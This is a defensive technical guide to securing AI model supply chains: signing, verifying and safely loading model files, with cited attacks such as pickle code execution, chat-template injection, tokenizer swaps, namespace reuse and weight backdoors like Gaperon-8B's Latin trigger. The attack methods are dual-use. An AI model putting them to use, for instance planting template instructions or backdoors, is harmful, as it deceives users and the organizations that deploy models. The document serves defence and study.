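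A producer should also check that verification fails when it should. Before version 1.0.1, the command-line tool had a bug that made it report success even when the signature was wrong. The producer can test for such a bug by changing one byte in a copy of the release and confirming that verification fails.

### How long hashing takes

Hashing is the slowest part of signing because the computer has to read every byte. Sigstore timed an early version of the tool on a 14 GB model, in a single run. On a machine with 48 virtual processor cores, signing took 12.2 seconds without parallel hashing and 2.1 seconds when the tool split the files into 1 GB pieces and hashed them in parallel. On a machine with two cores, it took about two minutes either way.

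The table scales these times in proportion to file size. A model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2,000 GB.

| Model | 48 cores, not parallel | 48 cores, parallel | 2 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB (measured) | 12.2 s | 2.1 s | About 2 min |
| The company's model, 16 GB | 14 s | 2.4 s | About 2 min 20 s |
| A trillion parameters, 2,000 GB | 29 min | 5 min | Almost 5 h |

The five-minute figure is uncertain. The machine had 200 GB of memory, so it may have read the 14 GB model from memory, whereas 2,000 GB would have to come from disks. If the disks deliver 2 GB per second, reading the files takes about 17 minutes however many cores are available. Even so, this adds little time to a training run that lasted weeks.

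By default, the current tool hashes whole files, several at a time. At the single-stream speed of about 1.15 GB per second, the company's four 4 GB files would together take around 3.5 seconds. Splitting files helps most when one is much larger than the others, but it makes the manifest longer.

### Why the signature must cover more than the weights

Some producers publish digests only for the large weight files. An attacker can then change how the model behaves by editing one of the small files, and every published digest will still match.

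Suppose "enable" and "disable" are each a single token in the company's tokenizer, and an intruder swaps their ID numbers. When a customer asks how to enable the firewall, the model receives a question about disabling it and correctly explains how to switch it off. When the tokenizer converts the answer back into text, it prints "enable" wherever the model chose "disable". The customer reads "To enable the firewall, untick this box" and turns the firewall off.

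The chat template gives an attacker more freedom. One added line could tell the model to recommend a particular website whenever somebody asks about passwords. Changing a number in the configuration that controls how the model tracks word order could spoil its answers to long questions. A user would probably take this for poor quality and not suspect tampering.

A manifest of all nine files exposes each of these changes. It also exposes added files, unless the verifier uses an option, introduced in version 1.1.0, to ignore files not in the manifest. That option is risky for models because a loading program may run a Python file it finds in the folder.

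### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

The OMS tool can sign with a bare key, a certificate or Sigstore's online service. OpenSSF notes that all three methods use the same hashing scheme and signature format. They differ in what the signature shows and how much damage a thief can do.

| Method | What a valid signature shows | What a thief can do | How the misuse comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The holder of this key signed the manifest | Sign anything until acquirers stop trusting the key | Somebody finds a bad file with a valid signature |
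| Certificate from an authority | The holder of a key that the authority linked to the company signed it | Sign anything until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it | Somebody finds a bad file with a valid signature |
| Sigstore | Somebody with access to this account or build workflow signed it at a recorded time | With the one-time key, almost nothing; with the account, sign until the company regains control | An unexpected entry appears in a public log |

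A thief who copies a long-lived signing key can use it on any computer without the company noticing. Once the company learns of the theft, it has to sign every earlier release again with a new key, because a plain signature has no trustworthy date and acquirers can't distinguish the old signatures from forgeries. Keeping the key in a hardware device that signs without revealing it reduces the risk, because a thief then needs access to the device and can't copy the key.

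A certificate authority saves acquirers from obtaining the company's public key separately. Revoking a stolen certificate helps only acquirers whose software checks for revocation. A self-signed certificate, which the OMS tool also accepts, provides no more assurance than a bare key because no certificate authority has signed it.

Google (2025) points out that the average developer doesn't want to manage keys or replace them after a theft. Sigstore avoids this by using a new key each time:

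1. The employee logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a short-lived token confirming the employee's identity.
2. The tool creates a key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the employee's email address. The certificate expires within minutes.
3. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signing in a public log. Anyone can read the log, but nobody can remove or change an entry without detection.

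A build platform can do the same without a person. On GitHub Actions, for example, the certificate names the workflow file that ran the job.

An attacker can't avoid the log, because the verifier requires proof that the log contains the signature. But an entry is useful only if somebody looks for it, so Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity. If the company signs one release a month, a second entry that month should trigger an investigation, even if the attacker hasn't yet published any files.

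The public log also shows who signed and when. IBM's *Signature verification* lists Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the address users should expect on its Granite models. A shared address like this keeps employees' names out of the log and still works after somebody leaves. Organizations that want more secrecy can run a private Sigstore service, but then outsiders can't watch for misuse.

None of these methods helps if an attacker changes the weights before the company signs them. The SolarWinds attackers altered the software during the build, and the company's normal process signed the result, although CoSAI cites the incident as a case of leaked signing keys. Attackers also altered the first malicious Ultralytics releases during the build, and the project's normal process signed them.

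### Who signs models now

NVIDIA is the largest publisher known to sign routinely. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature, but Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* dates model signing in NGC to July 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too.

Other projects describe their model signing as less mature. IBM calls it an experimental feature that may change in incompatible ways. Red Hat's version of the tool was still a "Tech Preview" in April 2026, according to PyPI (2026). Sigstore's release is labeled "Alpha", although its programming interface is stable.

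Google (2023) planned to build signing into the functions that machine-learning frameworks use to save and load models, and to have registries display a badge on signed models. Two years later, Maruseac and colleagues still described further library integrations as planned. Until frameworks sign and verify models by default, signing and verification remain extra steps that developers can skip.

These announcements don't show what share of published models are signed or how often acquirers check the signatures. Most of the organizations also helped develop the format, so their use of it is weak evidence of wider adoption.

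### When an intruder controls the registry

Registries commonly show a digest beside each file, calculated from the copy on their own servers. Users can check a download against this digest to detect missing or damaged data. If an intruder replaces a weight file, the registry can calculate a new digest for the replacement, and intact downloads of the replacement will match it.

The company signs the model outside the registry, so somebody who controls only the registry can't forge the signature. The signature protects acquirers from a model altered by a compromised distributor only if they check it and know whose signature to expect, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is too strong.

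PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, shows why the expected identity matters. Researchers altered an open model and uploaded it under a name that differed from the real developer's by one letter. Google says signing makes such attacks detectable, since the altered model either fails verification or can be traced to the attacker. But an attacker can sign a model under a lookalike name with a valid certificate, and an acquirer who checks only that some valid signature exists will accept it.

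The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gave acquirers reason to check whether downloaded models were still the ones their producers had uploaded. The registry's own digests can't rule out that someone altered a stored model, though the break-in alone doesn't show that anyone did. If the producer signed a model before the break-in, an acquirer can use the signature to check that model without relying on the registry.

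CoSAI suggests that registries reject uploads with invalid signatures or with files the manifest doesn't list. This protects people who never check signatures, as long as the registry is secure. A registry that also signs models, as NVIDIA does in NGC, should keep its signing system separate from its storage so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

### Quantized, converted, merged and fine-tuned models

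Users often want a smaller or specialized version of a model. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the company's weights from 16 GB to about 4 GB. Converting the weights to another file format keeps the same numbers but arranges them differently. Merging adds an adapter's changes to the main weights. Users may also fine-tune the model, as the company did in run 17.

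All four processes produce files with new digests, so the original signature no longer matches. The signature check should fail, because the company never approved those files, but the failure doesn't show whether the new version is an honest conversion or a malicious one.

PS.2.1.R2 is to provide digital signatures for changes to AI models, but Booth and colleagues don't define a change. CoSAI says that producers must sign every model they derive from another, whether by retraining, fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another), quantization or any other technique. So if a volunteer quantizes the company's model, the volunteer signs the new version, and acquirers have to decide whether they trust that person.

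The signature should come with a link to the parent model. A provenance statement for a quantized version could give the digest of the company's manifest and the conversion program's name, version and settings. An acquirer can follow these links from the quantized model to the company's release and then to the base model. If someone finds a flaw in the base model, the same links help identify every version that inherited it.

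An acquirer can sometimes test a link by repeating the conversion:

| Change | What happens to the weights | How to check the link to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | The numbers stay the same | Load both versions and compare every number |
| Simple quantization | Each number is rounded separately | Repeat it with the same program and settings, then compare digests |
| Merging an adapter | The numbers that the adapter affects change | Repeat it; small rounding differences may appear on other hardware |
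| Fine-tuning | Almost all the numbers may change | Repeat the training, with all the difficulties that involves |

The first two checks take minutes and avoid most of the problems of rebuilding a model, because they involve no long sums whose order might vary. Quantization methods that also adjust the weights using sample data are harder to repeat exactly. A company that publishes several formats could run the checks itself before signing.

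Correcting the chat template also requires the company to sign a new manifest, but the weight digests in it stay the same. An acquirer can therefore keep the 16 GB of weights already on disk and download only the new template.

The project's developers have discussed where to keep links and other claims. CoSAI suggests that the signed statement could have new fields, such as one for a model card. But in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean wants to keep other attestations outside the model's signature because they accumulate over time. If the signature covered a file of attestations, adding a later security scan to that file would invalidate the signature for the whole model.

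Keeping attestations separate from the model's signature seems better for models that stay in use for years. But someone could delete an attestation without affecting the signature, so acquirers who need an attestation have to require its presence.

The tool doesn't yet make this separation automatically. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed leaving attestation files out by default, but this was still a draft in April 2026 while the developers waited for a more general proposal on exclusions. In the meantime, the company can store attestations outside the model's folder or list them as excluded paths.

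### Protecting the stored weights

A signature can show that weights have changed, but it can't prevent the change or restore the original. Booth and colleagues therefore also recommend giving people and programs only the access they need (PS.1.1.R2 and PS.1.3.R3). They recommend keeping weights separate from training data (PS.1.3.R1) and storing reward models separately from both (PS.1.1.R3). A reward model is a trained alternative to reward code, so an intruder who alters it can influence the next training run without touching the weights of the model being trained.

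Separate folders achieve little if the same account can write to all of them. The company could give each store its own permissions:

| Store | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data team | The data team and training jobs |
| Checkpoints and unreleased weights | The training platform | Training and testing jobs |
| Reward models, if later runs need them | A separate reward-training job | A service that returns only scores |
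| Release archive | The release job, after two approvals | A few named employees |

The second row omits engineers because they can study a model by submitting test jobs and reading the results, which Booth and colleagues call indirect access. This makes theft harder, and an intruder with an engineer's stolen password can no longer overwrite the weights.

The two approvals in the last row are an example of multi-party authorization, one of the extra protections in PS.1.3.R4. Each approver should compare the digests on a separate computer, because a compromised release machine could display the correct digests and sign different ones. The approvers also need separate logins, so that an attacker can't easily take over both.

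PS.1.3.R4 also lists air-gapped environments, which have no network connection. Isolation would be excessive for weights the company intends to publish, but it might suit the key used to sign them.

### Archiving a release

The profile rates PS.3.1 Low, but a model's producer has more reason to keep an archive than most software companies. A lost program can usually be compiled again from its source code, but if this company loses its weights, it has to repeat run 17 and may end up with a slightly different model.

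Booth and colleagues recommend keeping more than the release files. PS.3.1.R1 adds version records for the tools that collected and prepared the data, R2 adds the reasons for choosing the model, and R3 adds documentation of the entire training process. For the company, the archive would contain:

- the nine files, the manifest and the signature;
- the provenance statements, resolved configuration and training log;
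- the lock file and container image;
- a note on why the company chose this base model;
- the base model itself, in case its developer withdraws it.

The two sets of weights take up about 32 GB, which is little compared with the checkpoints of a long run. In their 2025 draft, Booth and colleagues suggest read-only access for the people who need the archive and no access for anyone else. The company should also recompute the digests from time to time, since disks can fail without anyone noticing, and keep a second copy in case a damaged file needs to be restored.

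Old signatures must also remain verifiable. If the company signs with a bare key, it must preserve the public key and a record of when the key was in use. A Sigstore signature file already contains the certificate and the proof from the log, and Sigstore says current versions of its software can verify content offline.

### Old releases with valid signatures

Suppose the company discovers that the forum pairs used to train version 1 of its support model contained poisoned answers. It removes them, trains version 2 and signs the new release. Version 1 still has a valid signature, so an intruder at the registry could substitute the old files and their signature for version 2. Every digest would match the old manifest, and the signature check would succeed.

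The 2025 draft of the SSDF adds a practice on software updates, PS.4, which includes a task to provide robust rollback mechanisms (PS.4.3). Booth and colleagues give three examples: a failed update automatically restores the last working configuration, customers can return to an earlier version when they need to, and a protection mechanism prevents unauthorized returns to vulnerable versions.

The company therefore has to keep version 1 available to some people and stop others from loading it by accident. A customer may have a good reason to go back to it, for instance if version 2 answers billing questions badly. Archiving version 1 makes this possible, but an administrator who knows about the poisoned data should have to approve the return.

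Three additions would make an unauthorized return harder:

- *A version number under the signature.* The OMS format has an optional section for custom fields, but Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as still to come. A simple alternative is to put the version number in the configuration file, which the manifest covers.
- *A signed list of current and withdrawn releases.* The list needs an expiry date, or an intruder could keep serving an old copy that doesn't mention the withdrawal.
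- *A record on the user's side.* The loading program remembers the highest version it has accepted and refuses anything lower unless an administrator approves it.

Revoking the signing certificate is a poor substitute for the list. If the company used one certificate for every release, revoking it could make the safe versions fail verification along with version 1. With Sigstore, the certificate expired minutes after signing, so revoking it would not help.

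## Checking a model when it is acquired and loaded

A retailer that sells the company's routers wants to run the support model on its own servers, so it downloads the nine signed files from the public registry. This makes the retailer an acquirer, and under PW.4.4, which the AI profile rates High priority, it should verify, scan and test the files before using them. PW.6.1 suggests that producers consider a safer serialization format, but the retailer has to check which format it received.

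PW.4.4 applies throughout a component's life cycle, so a single check at download is not enough. The retailer's servers will read the files again at every restart. The profile by Booth and colleagues does not cover deployment and operation and gives no method for checking those later loads, so the retailer needs its own rule for them.

### The acquirer's procedure

1. *Choose the expected signer and the exact revision.* Before downloading anything, an employee looks up on the company's website which identity signs its models. The employee also notes the full commit identifier of the version the retailer wants.
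2. *Download to quarantine.* The files go to a machine that holds no passwords or access keys, in a folder that production servers cannot read. The employee uses a plain download command, because many libraries have a loading function that downloads a model and opens it in one step.
3. *Verify.* The signing tool checks the signature, the signer's identity and the nine digests, and reports an error if it finds a tenth file. The employee also checks that the company has not withdrawn this version.
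4. *Inspect the formats.* The employee lists the format of every file, going by its contents as well as its extension, and looks inside any archives.
5. *Scan and read.* A scanner checks the files for malicious code, and a person reads the Python file, the configuration and the chat template.
6. *Load with restricted privileges.* The first load takes place in a container with no network connection, no credentials and read-only access to the model. The retailer tests the model's behaviour there too.
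7. *Approve.* The retailer copies the files to an internal store, and production servers load models only from that store.

The last two steps follow examples in the 2025 draft of the SSDF. Booth and colleagues mention testing third-party executable code in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access (PW.8.1), and suggest that an organization host vetted open-source components in its own repositories (PW.4.1).

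If any step fails, the retailer should refuse the model. Printing a warning and continuing gives no protection, and neither does rerunning the command with verification switched off. Some failures are innocent, such as a wrong digest caused by an interrupted download, so the employee can try the download once more. After a second mismatch, the employee should send the files to the security team, and nobody should delete them.

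### Why the bytes loaded must be the bytes verified

If the retailer verifies the files on a shared disk at 09:00 and a server loads them at 09:05, anyone who can write to the disk has five minutes to replace a weight file. The server will load the replacement even though the 09:00 check was correct. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The loaded model can differ from the verified one in ways that are easy to miss. If the loading script contains the model's name rather than a folder path, the library may fetch a fresh copy from the registry instead of using the verified one. Loading programs also often memory-map weight files, reading parts from disk as needed, so a change to a file can reach the model after loading has begun.

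*Pickle in the Middle*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes a flaw of this kind in Google's software for uploading models to its Vertex AI service. The software placed each upload in a storage bucket with a predictable name and did not check who owned the bucket. An attacker could therefore intercept a customer's upload, substitute a malicious model and run code on the machines that served it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The flaw affected users who had not chosen their own bucket. Google fixed it in version 1.148.0, and Unit 42 saw no attacks that used it. Verifying the model before upload would not have protected a customer, because the attacker substituted the malicious model afterwards.

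The retailer can close the gap in two ways:

- *Prevent changes after the check.* The internal store names each model's folder after the digest of its manifest, and only the approval job can write there. Production servers have no connection to the public registry, so a script that asks for a model by name fails.
- *Check again at each load.* The loading program reads a file into memory, computes the digest of that copy and builds the model from the same copy. For the company's model this adds around 14 seconds.

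The second method also protects against an intruder who gains write access to the store, provided the manifest and the expected signer's identity are stored where the intruder can't change them. A retailer that restarts its servers once a day can easily use both methods.

### Pickle files are instructions

Python programmers commonly save objects with a built-in module called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when a program loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small virtual machine inside Python runs these instructions. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that later instructions use.

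Rebuilding a model's weights might involve these instructions:

1. Import the function that creates a dictionary (a list of names with a value for each) and call it.
2. Import the function that builds a tensor, which is a block of numbers.
3. Put the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers on the stack.
4. Call the function from step 2 with those values.
5. Store the result in the dictionary under the name of a layer.

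Steps 1 and 2 can name almost any function in Python or an installed library, including functions that run operating-system commands. Pickle's designers allowed this so that libraries could specify how to rebuild their objects. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find a bug. The malicious function runs during loading, before anyone queries the model, and normally with all the rights of the user who opened the file.

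Security researchers have warned about this danger since 2011. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

PyTorch's file format is a container with pickle files inside. Training checkpoints often use it because they hold the optimizer's state and other data besides weights. If an intruder had replaced the step-1,000 checkpoint of run 17 with a malicious pickle, loading it could have given the intruder control of the training machines as well as the model. In 2025, Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, described unsafe checkpoint loading in NVIDIA's Merlin library and advised developers never to assume that checkpoint files are safe.

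Other formats give a file less freedom:

| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (often .pkl, .pt, .pth, .bin or .joblib) | Instructions for rebuilding objects | Yes, unless the loader restricts them |
| HDF5, an older Keras format | Weights and a description of the layers | Yes, if the description contains code and the loader accepts it |
| TensorFlow SavedModel and ONNX | Weights and the operations that use them | Attackers could abuse some operations in certain settings; Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks |
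| GGUF | Weights and settings, often including the chat template | Not by itself, but another program runs the template |
| Safetensors | Weights and a short text header | Not by itself |

### The layout of a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A file has three parts:

- *The header length.* The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, for instance 21,000.
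- *The header.* The next 21,000 bytes are text in JSON, a common format for structured data. The text lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor.
- *The numbers.* The rest of the file is the weights themselves, one after another.

An entry in the header might look like this:

```
"layer0.query": {
    "dtype": "BF16",
    "shape": [4096, 4096],
    "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]
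}
```

Each BF16 number takes up 2 bytes. The tensor has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, so it needs 33,554,432 bytes, which matches the length given by the offsets. A loader can make this comparison for every tensor and reject the file if any lengths don't match. Otherwise, it copies the numbers into memory. The header has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a malicious file has no equivalent of step 2 in the pickle example.

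The layout also lets the retailer compare the names and shapes with the configuration by reading only the first few kilobytes of a 4 GB file, without loading any weights.

A bug in the loader could still cause trouble, although outside experts have audited the safetensors code. The format also accepts any numbers, so weights that produce harmful behaviour will still load.

If a producer offers only pickle files, the acquirer can convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine. Malicious code may run there during the conversion and may alter the weights, but the resulting files can contain only numbers and text. The acquirer should then sign the new files and keep a record of the originals.

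Many repositories contain both formats, because producers who switch to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software. By default, Hugging Face's Transformers library loads pickle if it finds no safetensors file. An intruder can therefore make the library load the pickle file by deleting the safetensors one. The retailer should set the option that accepts only safetensors, so that loading fails if the safetensors file is missing.

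### Code beside safe weight files

Transformers won't run the custom Python file in the company's release unless the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Setting it lets the file's author run arbitrary code on the user's machine, as the author of a pickle file can, whatever format the weights are in. The configuration can also refer to Python code in a different repository, and pinning the model's revision does not pin that code. The retailer should copy the code into its own store and review it there.

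A model's configuration file can be dangerous even if the model includes no Python file. In January 2026 Unit 42 described flaws in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, which came from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Each library used a name in the model's metadata to choose which part of its own code to run, but didn't check that the name belonged to the library. Anyone who altered the file could therefore make the library run any function. Uni2TS read the name from the configuration file stored beside the weights. FlexTok could also read it from the safetensors header, which has room for free text. The safetensors format worked as designed, and the flaw was in FlexTok's handling of that text.

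All three developers fixed their libraries in 2025 by restricting which code a model's metadata can name. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used the flaws. The problem may be wider, though, because in October 2025 Unit 42 counted more than 100 Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them relied on Hydra, the configuration tool behind all three flaws. Hugging Face did not mark files in the safetensors or NeMo formats as potentially unsafe, so a retailer that looked only for pickle warnings would have seen no warning about these files.

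Chat templates are small programs too. Most are written in a language called Jinja, and software that uses them should run them in a sandbox. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) caused by running templates without a sandbox. A malicious template could execute commands on the user's machine, and because GGUF files contain the template, a user could receive it by downloading a single weight file.

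A template can add an instruction to every conversation even when it runs in a sandbox, so a reviewer has to read it. Templates usually take only a few minutes to read, and at each update the reviewer needs to check only the changed lines.

### Flaws in restricted loaders

A restricted loader opens a pickle file but calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch added one in version 1.13 as the `weights_only` option and made it the default in version 2.6. The new default is an example of PW.9, the SSDF practice on secure settings, and it protects users who don't know what pickle is.

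OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in earlier versions of PyTorch that allowed a malicious model to run code even with `weights_only` switched on. Its severity score is 9.3, which is rated "critical". OSV lists version 2.5.1 and everything before it as vulnerable and 2.6.0 as the first fixed version, so upgrading to 2.6 gave users both the fix and the safer default. Users who stayed on 2.5.1 and set the option themselves had less protection than they thought. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the option as safe.

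The problem continued after version 2.6. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports another PyTorch flaw that defeats `weights_only`, this one caused by a memory-handling error. Cherny also found a new flaw in NeMo that ran an attacker's code when a user imported a malicious model. She works for Cato Networks, which sells security products and so gains from alarming titles, but the NeMo flaw has its own entry in the public vulnerability list.

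Keras, another machine-learning library, has had similar trouble with its "safe mode", which should refuse code stored in a model:

- CVE-2025-1550 allowed an altered configuration inside a model archive to run code with safe mode on. The developers fixed this in version 3.9.
- CVE-2025-8747 was a way around that protection, which they fixed in version 3.11.
- CVE-2025-9905 concerned the older HDF5 format, for which Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting. A later 3.11 release fixed it.

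Restricted loading is still worth using because it stops ordinary malicious files. But the retailer should keep the isolated container too, because a malicious file that gets past the loader there can't reach passwords or the network. The retailer also has to keep its libraries up to date. Booth and colleagues recommend under RV.1.1.R3 that organizations watch vulnerability databases for problems in machine-learning frameworks, and a retailer that did so would have learned about the PyTorch flaw in April 2025.

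### How common pickle files are

Kellas and colleagues used file extensions to identify the formats of models on Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, the last month of the study, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained at least one pickle model. People downloaded the repositories with only pickle models more than 400 million times a month, and the number was still rising.

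They then tested how many of these models PyTorch's restricted loader would accept. They took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories and managed to analyze 1,426, comparing the functions each model called with PyTorch's approved list. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model called a function not on the list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the final month.

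To load such a model, a user has to approve the extra functions by hand or turn the restriction off. Some libraries make this choice for the user. The language library flair, for example, disables the restricted loader in its own code because its models won't load otherwise. The retailer should therefore check whether a library overrides PyTorch's default before relying on that default.

### How well scanners and loaders work

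Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to accept more of these models safely. PyTorch uses the same approved list for every model, whereas PickleBall makes a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to identify which functions a genuine model could need, then blocks all others during loading. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds, and using it slowed loading by a median of 1.75%.

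The test used 252 harmless models from Hugging Face, covering 16 libraries, and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research. It compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners. ModelScan examines a file without running it, and ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what it does.

| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
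| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The two loaders blocked every malicious model because they reject anything not on their allowlists. The scanners look for signs of known dangers, and nobody can list every danger in advance. Malicious files have evaded both scanners, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe.

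The 95 models that PyTorch's loader rejected all came from four of the 16 libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. PickleBall's improvement also varied by library. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models but only 15 of the 51 from the newer YOLO version, and it failed on two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepted. Acquirers should test PickleBall on the libraries they use, because the overall figure of 79.8% depends heavily on which libraries the researchers chose.

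The perfect score against malicious models also warrants some caution, because PickleBall still permits hundreds of functions for each library. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combines permitted functions to do harm, but they did not rule one out.

False alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where a quarter of the models were malicious. If the retailer scans 1,000 models and one is malicious, ModelScan's error rates imply an 89% chance of catching it, but also about 63 false alarms (999 × 16/252). An employee who has investigated dozens of harmless models may start approving flagged models without looking. Accepting only safetensors files reduces the number of models that need this kind of scan, although the Python files and configurations that come with them still need checking.

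### A model's name is not its identity

Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's name and the model's name. Many programs specify only this identifier and fetch whatever the registry returns. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name and upload a different model under the old identifier.

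They explain the danger with an invented dental company, DentalAI, whose popular model toothfAIry detects cavities. It can lose its name in two ways:

- *Deletion.* DentalAI deletes its account. Programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry get an error, so their users at least notice that something is wrong. If a stranger registers the name and uploads a malicious toothfAIry, the programs start working again.
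- *Transfer.* Another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs never fail. Once a stranger registers DentalAI, the redirect stops and the same requests return the stranger's model.

The second case is worse because users get no warning. A program that has worked without interruption for two years can load a different owner's model on its next restart.

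Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offer models from Hugging Face. In both catalogs, they found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own machine. Deploying the models gave them access to the serving environment on both platforms. On Vertex AI this was a container with limited access, but on Azure they obtained the permissions of the service that ran the model, which could serve as a foothold in a customer's account. They removed the code after the tests.

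They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google has scanned its catalog daily since they reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks deployment of models whose authors have disappeared. This protects Vertex AI customers, but not a retailer whose own script contains an abandoned name.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* quotes Garrett Calpouzos of Sonatype, who calls it "repo-jacking by another name" and notes that some software registries hold back names to prevent such attacks. A registry could remove most of the problem for everybody by never releasing old names, but acquirers can't make that decision.

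### Pinning and checking the signer

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to pin each model to a specific commit. A commit identifier is a digest that depends on the repository's contents and history, so a stranger who registers the old name can't create a different model with the same identifier. The retailer's program requests a commit that the new repository doesn't have, so the download fails. The pin has to be a full commit identifier, because a label such as "main" can move to a new version.

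They also recommend keeping a copy of important models in controlled storage and searching code for references to models. The search should include default settings, comments and example notebooks, since a developer may copy a name from any of these.

A pin does not help if the retailer copied it from the wrong repository, and a loading program generally trusts the registry to send the right files for a commit. Checking the signer covers both cases:

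| What happens | With a pinned commit | With a check of the expected signer |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger registers the producer's old name | The download fails | Verification fails |
| A thief uses the producer's registry password to upload a bad version | The retailer keeps getting the old version | Verification fails, unless the thief can also sign |
| An intruder at the registry alters stored files | The retailer may receive them | Verification fails |
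| The retailer picks a lookalike name by mistake | The retailer gets the lookalike | Verification fails if the retailer learned the signer from the producer's website |
| The producer signs a harmful model | The retailer gets it | Verification succeeds |

The signer check needs a signature, which many models don't have. For an unsigned model, the retailer can record the digests of the first copy it examined and compare every later copy with them. This detects changes but cannot show that the first copy was genuine.

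A legitimate sale also changes the signer. If the new owner, Dentalligence, signs the next version of toothfAIry, verification will fail for everyone who expects DentalAI as the signer. An employee should then confirm the sale through another channel and decide whether to trust Dentalligence before changing the expected identity. A program that accepted new signers automatically would also accept signatures from strangers.

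Someone else can also reuse a signing identity. A Sigstore certificate may name an email address, and if DentalAI lets its domain expire, whoever buys the domain can recreate the address and probably sign as DentalAI. The retailer can limit this risk by setting an end date for each expected identity and removing the identities of producers that have closed.

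## Looking for backdoors in the weights

The retailer's copy of the support model has now passed every check on its files. The weights could still contain a backdoor that the company doesn't know about, such as one that came with the base model or the forum pairs.

In PW.7.2.R1, Booth and colleagues recommend scanning all AI models for backdoors, malware and vulnerabilities, but they don't specify a method or a pass mark. Scanners for malicious code in model files are easy to obtain, but they look for executable code, which a backdoor in the weights doesn't contain.

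### Why review becomes testing

For the same task, the 2025 draft by Booth and colleagues gives the example of expert reviewers who check code for backdoors. In a login program, a backdoor might look like this:

```
if password == "xk7-open": allow_login()
```

In source code, a reviewer who reaches the line containing a backdoor can see both its trigger and its effect, but weights have no such line. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a backdoor in Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers deliberately planted a harmless trigger during training. The trigger is a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. About ten attention heads (small units that pass information between tokens), spread over four layers, jointly detect the phrase, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The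 researchers could trace this because they knew the phrase and could compare runs with and without it, which a reviewer who doesn't know the phrase can't do.

The remaining option is to run the model and watch what it does, which falls under PW.8. Under PW.8.1.R1, Booth and colleagues list several kinds of test that suit models, including red teaming (playing the attacker) and adversarial testing. Under PW.8.2.R1, they recommend testing all models for vulnerabilities.

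### How much random testing shows

Suppose the company puts 3,000 randomly chosen customer questions to the model, checks every answer and finds nothing harmful. By the same calculation as for a random sample of training documents, it can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such questions. In general, if *n* random prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

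This holds only for questions drawn the same way. An attacker will choose a trigger that customers never type, so the model may fail on every question the attacker asks even if it never fails on customers' questions.

Random text is no better. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three particular tokens in order, a random draw of three tokens has 1 chance in 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, of matching it. In the speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a model of this size answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. At that speed, one prompt for each possible trigger would take:

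| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 100,000 | 43 minutes |
| Two tokens | 10 billion | About 8 years |
| Three tokens | 10¹⁵ | More than 800,000 years |

Longer prompts improve the odds a little. A random 100-token prompt contains 98 three-token sequences, but testing would still take thousands of years.

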